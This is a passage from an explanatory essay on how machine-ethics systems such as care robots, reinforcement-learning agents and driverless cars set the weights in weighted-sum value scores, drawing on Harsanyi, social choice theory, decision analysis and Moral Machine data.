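The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so two robots can satisfy all three premises and choose different actions. A robot with stakeholder weights of 0.8 for the resident and 0.2 for her daughter chooses Report. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, Report scores 5.68, Remind 5.95 and Log 5.56, so the other robot chooses Remind.

Harsanyi's premises also allow a robot to give someone a negative weight. Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive Nao, which gave the human a weight of −1, satisfies them because it is indifferent between options whenever the human is. Greaves's version of the theorem excludes such a robot by using a stronger condition: an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This condition makes every weight positive but doesn't determine its size.

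The weights also have no meaning until someone fixes the scale of each person's utility. If a programmer divides all the daughter's utilities by four, the new numbers describe the same preferences. But with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this has the same effect as cutting the value weight on her wellbeing from 1 to 0.25, so the robot switches to Remind. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scales are given a meaning beyond each person's preferences.

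### A chooser who might be anyone

Harsanyi's argument for equal weights asks what a rational person would choose if she had the same chance of being each member of society. She would take on that person's tastes as well as her circumstances. With $n$ people, her expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$$

so each person's weight is simply the chance of being her. Harsanyi thought that this is what it means to take an impartial moral point of view. As *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes, he didn't think he needed a further ethical assumption to get from rational impartial preferences to the average.

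In the medication example, someone with an even chance of being the resident or her daughter would expect 7.25 from Report, 5.5 from Remind and about 3.9 from Log. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would choose the option that makes the worst position as good as possible. This rule selects Report too, since its lowest total is 5.5, compared with 5 for Remind and 2 for Log.

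If the daughter counts as much as her mother, as Harsanyi's impartiality requires, weights of 0.8 for the mother and 0.2 for the daughter make sense only as a conversion between their scales, with a point on the daughter's scale worth a quarter of a point on her mother's. A designer who thinks the mother should count for more because the medicine is hers departs from that impartiality and needs another argument, perhaps one based on her rights. The conversion also assumes that two people's utilities can be measured on one scale, which many economists doubt.

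### Do these utilities measure wellbeing?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, because his utilities measure preferences between gambles rather than the wellbeing that utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose that three outcomes would give the daughter a wellbeing of 0, 5 and 10. She is cautious, so she would give up the middle outcome for a gamble between the other two only if the chance of the best one were above 75%. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are then 0, 7.5 and 10. The order of the outcomes is the same, but the step from 0 to 5 in wellbeing now counts three times as much as the step from 5 to 10. A robot that adds these utilities gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

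Harsanyi replied that Sen would choose the same policies while refusing to call the numbers welfare, and he described this refusal as a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She compares wellbeing with the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, surface or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't specify which. She argues that "wellbeing" was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using gambles. But she accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

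This defence works less well for robots, because their designers usually do have another measure, such as a nurse's rating out of 10 or Ramanayake and Nallur's estimates from the type of medicine and the number of missed doses. These numbers don't come from asking people about gambles. If the resident would refuse the coin toss that her totals imply she should accept, the numbers aren't her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding them.

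### Is a coin toss fairer?

Another objection is to the premise that the collective ranking satisfies expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond raised it in 1967, and Segal illustrates it in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* with one kidney and two patients. Each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, so giving it to either one produces a total of 1. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which also adds up to 1. Tossing a coin and handing the kidney to the first patient are therefore equally good by Harsanyi's sum, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave both patients a fair chance.

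*Fairness and risk attitudes* explains why expected utility theory can't easily accommodate this. If the coin lands heads, the first patient gets the kidney under either policy. If it lands tails, the toss gives the kidney to the second patient instead, which is equally good. The toss never leads to a better result, so under the theory it can't be better overall.

Winfield's rescue robot faced a similar choice when two stand-ins for humans were in equal danger. A designer who agrees with Diamond could have it toss a coin whenever two actions tie, and a weighted score allows this. But if the kidney would bring the second patient a benefit of 0.99 instead of 1, giving it to the first patient scores 1 and the toss scores 0.995, so the robot must favour the first patient. Someone who cares about fair chances would probably still want the toss.

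The philosopher John Broome replies by including fairness in the description of the outcome. Missing out after a fair toss is then different from missing out because nobody considered you. If missing out after a fair toss has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the toss scores about 1.1 and is chosen. *Fairness and risk attitudes* warns that this doesn't settle how to redescribe outcomes, or whether that can be done without contradiction. Redescribing outcomes also makes the theory harder to test, since a designer could explain away almost any awkward choice by adding a detail to the outcome. Harsanyi rejected Diamond's intuition and argued that giving artificial lotteries a moral role would lead to very counterintuitive policies.

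### When people make different predictions

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the resident and her daughter disagree about the tablets, and the robot could ask a care worker to decide. Whoever wins gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 0. If the robot doesn't ask, each gets 6. Each woman is 80% sure the care worker will agree with her, so each expects 8, and both want the robot to ask. But the total is 10 if the robot asks, whoever wins, and 12 if it doesn't, so a robot that gives the two women equal weight won't ask, whatever probability it uses.

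Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that this conflict is general. If the collective must have its own consistent probabilities and utilities, and must follow unanimous preferences, the only solution is a dictatorship, where it adopts one person's preferences. If it must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, there is no solution. These results assume, roughly, that nobody's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of other people's, and there may be exceptions when this assumption fails. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers an insurer who wants to combine several experts' rankings, and finds consistency and following unanimous preferences both so natural that it is hard to give up either.

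Many economists blame the unanimity, which they call spurious because it depends on contradictory beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone agrees to a two-thirds rule, though at least one side must be wrong. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the collective to follow unanimous preferences only when they involve identical beliefs. The collective's utility is then again a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted combination of individual probabilities. Under this condition, the robot may refuse to ask the care worker.

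Letting people be unsure of their probabilities doesn't help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows each person to treat some probabilities as more plausible than others. The collective must still ignore someone unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight difference causes the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who consider the same range of probabilities plausible.

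The AI researcher Andrew Critch keeps the unanimity and lets the weights change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who jointly acquire a machine, such as a couple with a domestic robot. They want a Pareto optimal policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other, with each judging by her own beliefs. If the robot can choose randomly between policies, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, without dents. Every Pareto optimal policy is on the edge of this shape and maximises some weighted sum. But the robot then observes things that one person predicted better than the other, and its weights have to change:

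$$w_i' = \frac{w_i P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(o)}$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that person $i$ gave to what the robot has observed, given its actions.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from half. A robot with fixed weights can't give both of them an expected 27. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because two halves give a total utility of 40 and a whole cake gives only 30.

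The same rule can change what happens in the medication example. Suppose the resident starts with a weight of 0.95 and her daughter with 0.05, so the robot reminds the resident to take her tablet. The resident gives a 90% chance that she will take it after a reminder, and her daughter gives 40%, but the resident doesn't take it.

| | Resident | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.95 | 0.05 |
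| Her probability of a missed dose | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight × probability | 0.095 | 0.03 |
| New weight | 0.76 | 0.24 |

With the same scores as before, Report now totals 6.34, Remind 5.76 and Log 4.85, so the robot reports her. A full calculation would also update each woman's scores using her own beliefs. If the resident had taken the tablet, her weight would have risen to about 0.98.

The daughter gains influence because she predicted better, even though her interests matter no more than before. Critch compares this to settling a bet, which both people accepted because both expected to win. That may be a good reason to shift the weights between two owners, or two countries, who could otherwise build separate machines, but it is a poor one in a care home, where a resident with a failing memory might predict her own behaviour badly and so steadily lose her say over her care. The cake agreement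 is also an example of spurious unanimity, since it produces a total of 30 when sharing would produce 40. A care robot can record how often reminders work, so it seems better to base its predictions on those records and leave the weights alone.

When people share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the formula is the same as Harsanyi's. Critch's result doesn't determine what the starting weights should be, either. He points out that a policy that serves only one of the two people is also Pareto optimal.

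### A single duty for machines

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock defend a welfare-based ethics for machines. They argue that people have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose something good enough instead of searching for the best. They count an action as good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. In the medication example, Report might upset the resident and Log would worry her daughter, so Remind may be the only action that qualifies. In their conclusion, however, they say machines have a duty to produce the greatest good, which is a duty to maximise.

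Lucas and Comstock contrast EthEl, the Andersons' medication-reminder system, with an imagined successor called HedonMed. EthEl would never override the decision of a fully autonomous patient. HedonMed would treat autonomy as an important part of the patient's welfare, but would override her decision on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. When it lacked the time or information to calculate, it would follow ordinary moral rules, an idea they take from the philosopher R. M. Hare. They concede that the technology for HedonMed doesn't exist yet, and recommend such rules for machines in the meantime.

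Lucas and Comstock expect critics to object that nobody can put a number on friendship or integrity. A guest who is fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding can't make up for it by offering him fifteen dollars. Lucas and Comstock reply that every machine ethics has to put numbers on values, including one based on duties. EthEl, a duty-based system, rates each action from −2 to 2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. While the patient can safely wait, reminding her scores 0, 0 and −1, and not reminding her scores 0, 0 and 2. As the danger grows, the scores for reminding her become 2, 2 and −1. Lucas and Comstock add that patients find it strange to rate their pain from 1 to 10, but usually manage it.

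This is a fair reply to the Andersons, but a method can use numbers without adding them. The principle EthEl learned compares two actions duty by duty and checks whether the differences are large enough, so it doesn't need a total. A patient who rates her pain 8 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday has told the nurse that it is better, but not that it has halved. Adding her ratings to someone else's requires equal steps on both scales, and her answers don't establish that. A rule against overriding a competent patient's refusal doesn't need a scale, because the robot only has to determine whether she is competent and whether she has refused.

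## Weights set by designers and experts

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, so someone has to choose them. Programmers often do this themselves. Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn, for example, wrote fixed weights into a program for medical ethics. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options when their aims conflict, regard setting weights as skilled work. The weights set the exchange rates between values. If safety has twice the weight of autonomy, the robot will give up as much as two points of autonomy to gain one point of safety. An expert can misunderstand this rate, contradict herself about it or forget what a point stands for. An analyst can catch these mistakes without judging how much safety matters.

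### Asking an expert

Suppose a nurse has to set the value weights for the resident in the medication example. The quickest method is direct rating. She gives each value points for importance, and the programmer divides each value's points by the total. If she gives safety 100, wellbeing 80, autonomy 60 and dignity 40, the weights are about 0.36, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14. The resident's totals are then 6.4 for Report, 6 for Remind and 5 for Log. But the nurse has rated "safety" and "autonomy" in general, without knowing how much of either is at stake.

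In swing weighting, the nurse compares specific changes in score. She imagines an action with the worst available score on every value (3 for wellbeing, 2 for autonomy, 3 for safety and 3 for dignity), then picks the value she would most like to raise to its best available score. If she picks safety, the change from 3 to 9 gets 100 points, and she rates the other changes against it. Raising wellbeing from 3 to 8 might get 80 points, autonomy from 2 to 9 might get 60, and dignity from 3 to 8 might get 40. These points apply to whole changes, so the programmer divides them by the sizes of the changes (6 for safety, 5 for wellbeing, 7 for autonomy and 5 for dignity) to find how much a one-point increase in each score matters. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.34 for safety, 0.32 for wellbeing, 0.17 for autonomy and 0.16 for dignity.

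Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 book shaped the field, preferred trade-off questions. Here the nurse compares two imaginary actions that differ on only two values. One has a safety score of 3 and an autonomy score of 9. The other has a safety score of 6, and the analyst lowers its autonomy score until she finds the two actions equally good. If this happens at 5, then three points of safety are worth four of autonomy:

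$$3\,v_{\text{safety}} = 4\,v_{\text{autonomy}}$$

Because the weights add up to 1, two more questions linking wellbeing and dignity to the other values are enough to determine all four weights. Any extra question is a check on the earlier answers.

Trade-off questions can also show that the formula is wrong. Suppose the nurse would give up four points of autonomy for three of safety when the resident's autonomy score is 9, but only one point when it is 5. No constant weights fit both answers, so the programmer must change the autonomy scale or abandon the weighted sum. Direct rating would not have exposed the problem, because it produces a set of weights even when the nurse's preferences don't fit a weighted sum.

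In the analytic hierarchy process, developed by Thomas Saaty, the nurse compares the values in pairs and says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale up to 9. Her answers fill a table:

| | Safety | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Dignity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Wellbeing | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Autonomy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
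| Dignity | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

If $A$ is the table of comparisons, the weights $v$ are the solution of $Av = \lambda_{\max} v$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. When the answers fit together perfectly, as they do here, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of values, $n = 4$. Contradictions make it larger, and Saaty measures them with a consistency ratio:

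$$CR = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n-1)}{RI}$$

$RI$ is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random, about 0.90 for four values. Saaty's rule of thumb is to accept a table if its consistency ratio is at most 0.1.

Suppose the nurse had instead said that autonomy is twice as important as safety and kept her other answers the same. She would then rank safety above wellbeing, wellbeing above autonomy, and autonomy above safety. $\lambda_{\max}$ would rise to about 4.58 and the consistency ratio to about 0.22, so the analyst would ask her to reconsider her answers. But the check tests only consistency, so a nurse who consistently gave dignity almost no weight would pass.

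Some experts are willing only to rank the values. Rank-order centroid weights turn a ranking into numbers by averaging all the sets of weights that agree with it. The value in position $k$ gets

$$v_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

For four values, this gives 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. The resident's totals then depend heavily on the order:

| Order of importance | Report | Remind | Log |
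|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, wellbeing, autonomy, dignity | **7.33** | 6 | 4.19 |
| Autonomy, dignity, wellbeing, safety | 3.58 | 6 | **7.48** |

Adding the daughter with a stakeholder weight of 0.2 changes neither choice. A nurse who worries about missed doses could defend putting safety first, and one who worries about residents losing control of their lives could defend putting autonomy first. From either ranking, the method makes a point on the top value worth more than eight points on the bottom one. Neither nurse specified that ratio, and a nurse who gave the ranking may think the four values are nearly equal. With exactly equal weights, the resident's totals favour Remind.

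### A weight means nothing without a range

Whether safety matters more than autonomy has no answer until someone says how much safety and how much autonomy. This becomes a practical problem when a program normalises the scores for each decision, so that the worst available action gets 0 on a value and the best gets 10. The weight on a normalised value has to be proportional to

$$v_k \times (\text{best available score} - \text{worst available score})$$

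If the gap between the best and worst actions shrinks to a sixth of its former size, the programmer has to divide the weight by six before rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot normalises the resident's scores and uses the nurse's swing points. Later, the resident's doctor replaces the medicine with a mild painkiller. Missing a dose now matters much less, so the safety and wellbeing scores each range only from 6 for Log to 7 for Report. Remind keeps the same relative position between Log and Report.

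| | Range before | Swing points before | Range with the painkiller | Correct points with the painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 to 9 | 100 | 6 to 7 | 17 |
| Wellbeing | 3 to 8 | 80 | 6 to 7 | 16 |
| Autonomy | 2 to 9 | 60 | 2 to 9 | 60 |
| Dignity | 3 to 8 | 40 | 3 to 8 | 40 |

Normalisation stretches the small differences in safety and wellbeing back to the full 0 to 10 range, so the normalised scores are the same as before. If nobody changes the points, the resident's totals are still 6.4 for Report, 5.6 for Remind and 3.6 for Log, and the robot reports her for skipping a painkiller. With the correct points, the totals are 2.5, 5.7 and 7.5, and the robot logs the missed dose.

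People are bad at making this correction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) ran two experiments on it in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*. They suggested that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and are unwilling to change their weights just because someone has altered the list of options. For example, a nurse might think of the dangers of missed medicine in general and ignore the range on the form.

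Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this again in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Participants adjusted their weights when the range changed, but by less than the theory requires, averaging about 0.34 on an index where 1 is full adjustment. The bias was smaller when the researchers used a regression procedure than when participants stated the ratios between weights directly. Weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others, which counts against relying on the range people already have in mind. Fischer (1995) compared direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* and found that directly rated weights didn't respond to the range at all.

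These results favour swing or trade-off questions over direct rating, because both include the range in the question. They are also a reason not to normalise the scores separately for each decision. If 0 and 10 always stand for the same described conditions, such as a life-threatening emergency and no foreseeable danger, the nurse can set the weights once and a change of medicine will affect only the scores. Saaty's comparisons have the same weakness as direct rating unless the analyst adds the ranges, and the consistency ratio can't detect this weakness.

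### Calculating weights from variation

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose calculating the weights from simulations, because an expert can't answer questions while a computer runs thousands of them. In their military setting, a commander approves the ethical measures beforehand, the computer explores many courses of action, and the commander chooses from the few it returns. They add that an autonomous system could use the same method to weigh its options before deciding whether to fire.

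The computer simulates each option in many situations and calculates how much its scores on each measure vary. It then divides each option's variance by the total for that measure, which gives shares $p_{mr}$ for option $m$ and measure $r$. The weight depends on the entropy of these shares, which is high when they are nearly equal and low when one dominates:

$$H_r = -\sum_m p_{mr}\log p_{mr}, \qquad v_r = \frac{H_r}{\sum_j H_j}$$

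Akay and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of engaging, and "proportionality" for the ethical case for allowing it. The variances for force protection are 7.0 and 2.5, giving shares of 0.74 and 0.26. The variances for proportionality are 1.0 and 4.0, giving shares of 0.2 and 0.8. Akay and colleagues also try two other formulas, one that measures how far the shares differ from an expert's expectations and one that compares each measure's entropy with that of the rest.

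| Basis of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Entropy relative to the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

The weights based on the expert's expectations reverse the ranking. They give proportionality 0.93, although nobody had judged it to be thirteen times as important as force protection. The weight is high because the simulation departed further from the expert's expectations for proportionality than for force protection. For proportionality, the expert expected shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and the simulation produced 0.2 and 0.8.

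Akay and colleagues argue that casualties should have less weight if they are high in every scenario, because a measure that hardly varies can't help anyone choose. But if casualties are exactly the same under every option, they add the same amount to every total, so their weight makes no difference. If they differ slightly, a lower weight could give deaths that the commander could have prevented too little effect on the computer's totals.

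Akay and colleagues say that a measure should count for less if its variance is similar under every option, but the entropy formula gives such a measure the most weight, because entropy is highest when the variances are equal. Suppose the care robot simulates its three actions. The variance in the resident's dignity is 1 for every action, while the variance in her safety is 1 for Report, 9 for Remind and 1 for Log, because a reminder may or may not work. The formula gives dignity about 1.8 times the weight of safety. It would do the same if the variances for dignity were all 0.01, since it uses only each action's share of the total variance for a measure.

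Akay and colleagues accept that a measure's information content differs from its importance to a person. They rely on the commander, as decision maker, to build that importance into the range of each measure before the simulations start. The commander therefore makes the moral judgement, but the calculated weights can then distort it.

### The smallest weight that secures the behaviour

Another way to calculate weights starts from the behaviour that the designer requires. Researchers have developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, give the program three kinds of reward. $R_0$ is for its own task, $R_N$ is a penalty for breaking a norm,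 and $R_E$ is a bonus for praiseworthy acts. The program learns from a weighted sum:

$$R = R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

A policy counts as ethical if no other policy does better on the penalties or on the bonuses. Among ethical policies, the designer wants the one that does best on the task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, if an ethical policy exists and the environment is finite, some ethical weight $w_E$ makes such a policy the only kind worth learning. The idea of the proof is that raising $w_E$ eventually makes any given unethical policy worse than an ethical one. There are finitely many policies to consider, so a weight high enough for the most stubborn of them is high enough for all. Their algorithm finds that weight in three steps:

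1. Compute the policies that would be best for at least one positive value of $w_E$.
2. Pick out those that do best on the ethical rewards.
3. Find the values of $w_E$ at which these policies beat all the others.

They demonstrate it in a small game in which an agent finds rubbish in its path to a goal. The agent loses 10 ethical points if it throws the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 if it pushes the rubbish into a bin. It gains 20 task points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step before that. The table shows the expected rewards from the start of the game, with later rewards counting for less.

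| Policy | Task | Penalties | Bonuses | Best when $w_E$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Breaks no norm but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last two policies tie at a weight of 0.7, since 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71, and an agent trained with it learned to use the bin.

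The figure of 0.7 applies to the start of the game, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' general condition requires the ethical policy to beat the others from every state, which can take a larger weight. If someone moves or interrupts a robot, it may end up in a state its usual route would have avoided, so a care home should ask for a guarantee that holds from every state.

When there are several values, the designer has to rank them, and the algorithm looks for the smallest weights that make the robot follow the ranking. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) tried this with a simulated car that had to put safety first, comfort second and reaching its destination last. The smallest weights were 1 for reaching the destination and 0.75 and 0.55 for the other two values. The car learned to avoid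 both pedestrians and bumpy ground even though the lowest-ranked value had the highest weight, so the order of the weights did not match the car's priorities.

The computation needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of values. The 2023 algorithm handled seven values and almost a million states in under five hours, but most larger problems took more than ten hours. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) again uses a car and confirms that its behaviour changes with the order of the values.

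For larger environments, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a search (*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, 2025). In their game, five agents gather apples to survive, and some gather too slowly to survive without donations from the others. The researchers first train a reference policy that always puts ethical rewards before apples. They then train new agents with a weight on ethical rewards halfway between 0 and 10, and check whether these agents come close enough to the reference policy's ethical reward. If the agents do, the researchers try a lower weight next; otherwise, they try a higher one. Six rounds of training narrowed the answer to within 0.2.

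The resulting ethical weight was 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient gatherers and about 1.72 when four were. Agents trained with these weights donated their surplus, and the whole group survived in 100% and 98% of runs, respectively, compared with 10% and 66% when the ethical weight was zero. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and added little ethical reward, which is one reason to look for the smallest weight that works.

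The difference between 2.5 and 1.72 reflects how much reward the agents needed in order to donate, not how much beneficence matters, because the moral value and its rewards were the same in both versions of the game. Similarly, if a care home decides that the robot must not report the resident for one missed dose, any autonomy weight above about 0.36 achieves this, provided wellbeing, safety and dignity share the remaining weight equally. The care home has to make that decision before the weight can be set, and the weight can be no better than the decision.

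A fixed weight also can't express every requirement. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in a survival game where violations include killing a harmless animal for food. Some agents learned with fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. Others had a penalty that rose whenever their average number of violations exceeded a limit. Another group lost almost all credit for their game score in any episode with more than one violation.

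At the same average return, the worst tenth of episodes had 2.20 violations on average with fixed weights, 1.14 with the adjustable penalty and 1.04 with the limit on each episode. The averages over all episodes didn't show this difference. A fixed weight lets good episodes make up for bad ones, so a care robot could have a low average rate of overriding residents while repeatedly overriding one of them. This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, which concerns robots that must do as well as possible on the ethical rewards rather than keep violations within a permitted number.

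### Who may set the weights

A nurse or doctor can judge how dangerous a missed dose is, but this doesn't qualify them to say how much danger a resident should accept to keep control of her own life. Setting a value weight requires both judgements. The people affected could supply the weights instead, or a designer could survey the public, but these groups may know less about the danger.

*Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) argues that whoever designs the environment in which agents learn should decide how they balance their tasks against ethics. If each agent's owner decides, some will choose badly. A designer can prevent this by building the weight into the reward, because any agent that learns to maximise the reward will behave as the designer intended. This is a good argument when one owner's choice puts other people at risk. It is weaker in the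 resident's home, where she bears most of the risk herself, and it gives no reason to think that the designer's choice is right.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) discuss a care robot that must choose between obeying a user and making sure she gets her medicine. The answer depends partly on how urgent the medicine is. They leave the moral choice to human stakeholders, who deliberate in advance, and the robot only carries out the resulting rules. Following Rawls, they ask the stakeholders to choose as if they did not know who they would be in the situation. Townsend and colleagues don't claim that this produces correct choices, but they think a decision needs a record of the factors and reasons behind it.

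For a weighted score, such a record would have to include more than the weights. In the medication example, it should say what 0 and 10 mean on each scale, which medicines the nurse had in mind, and what she was asked and answered. It should name the other people consulted, including the resident, and say where they disagreed and who made the final decision. It should also list some test cases and the action the weights select in each, so that a reader who can't judge whether 0.34 is a reasonable weight for safety can still judge whether the robot should report a missed painkiller. If the doctor later changes the resident's prescription, a new nurse could see that the weights were meant for a more dangerous medicine and ask for a review.

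## Weights taken from the people affected

The resident in the medication example faces both the danger of a missed dose and the indignity of having a robot report her. On one view, only she can therefore legitimately decide how much each should count, and nurses and designers can only supply facts. A driverless car endangers everyone on the road, so on the same view the public would set its weights.

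Some people defend this view on grounds of authority, arguing that those who have to live with a machine's choices should have a say in them. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) describe participatory machine learning, a family of methods meant to make automated decisions more democratic by including stakeholders' views. Others defend it on grounds of accuracy. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue that ethicists have disagreed for centuries about the right principles, so a machine can use people's combined opinions instead, and that much of the noise in individual answers cancels out. The choice of voters can depend on which defence is used, because authority requires asking the people the robot will affect, while a large group of careful strangers might be more accurate.

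### Estimating weights from choices

Few people can state a weight, so researchers usually show them pairs of cases, ask which they would choose, and estimate the weights from the answers. A standard tool is the logit model. It gives each case $x$ a utility that is a weighted sum of its features, $U(x) = \sum_k \beta_k x_k$, and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the case with the higher utility:

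$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(x) - U(y))}}$$

If the utilities are equal, each case has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 raises the better case's chance to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. A computer searches for the values of $\beta$ that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a group of residents compare imaginary actions that differ by one point on one value. If they choose the safer action 73% of the time, then $\beta$ for safety is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. If they choose the action with more autonomy 62% of the time, $\beta$ for autonomy is about 0.5. Their choices imply that a point of safety is worth about two points of autonomy to them. Dividing each $\beta$ by the sum of all the $\beta$s gives the value weights. Only the ratios between the $\beta$s matter, because their size also depends on how consistently people choose. Tired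 residents who answer more haphazardly will have smaller $\beta$s even if their priorities are the same.

### Millions of votes on car crashes

The best-known collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which the visitor chose which of two groups the car should spare. The groups could be passengers or pedestrians, the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally, and the characters were of 20 kinds, including pregnant women, athletes and dogs. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, the site collected about 40 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

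*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the site's creators originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues, who included some of these creators, used the data to automate decisions. They took 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, and estimated a separate set of weights for each person. Their model uses the normal curve instead of the logit curve, which makes little practical difference. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single set so that a car could score its options in a split second. The car would use these weights only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

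"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" tests the averaging against a Borda count, a vote in which each voter ranks the options and gives more points to the higher ones. The voters were a sample of the 1.3 million models. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights and the vote selected the same option 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore gives nearly the same results as a vote among the models, but this doesn't show that the models represent the people. Visitors to the Moral Machine had supplied only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with known preferences, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4% of the time.

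Noothigattu and colleagues admit that these visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, and contrast them with the voters in a related project at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. In that project, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible destinations for the food, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This project better illustrates the view that affected people should set the weights, because the voters knew the work and were affected by the results.

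Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that their car can make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision need not be ethical. It adds that leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas was itself an ethical choice. Most people would agree with that choice, but the designers made it before anyone voted. So even when a system takes all its weights from the public, someone else decides what the public may weigh.

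### Breaking ties between kidney patients

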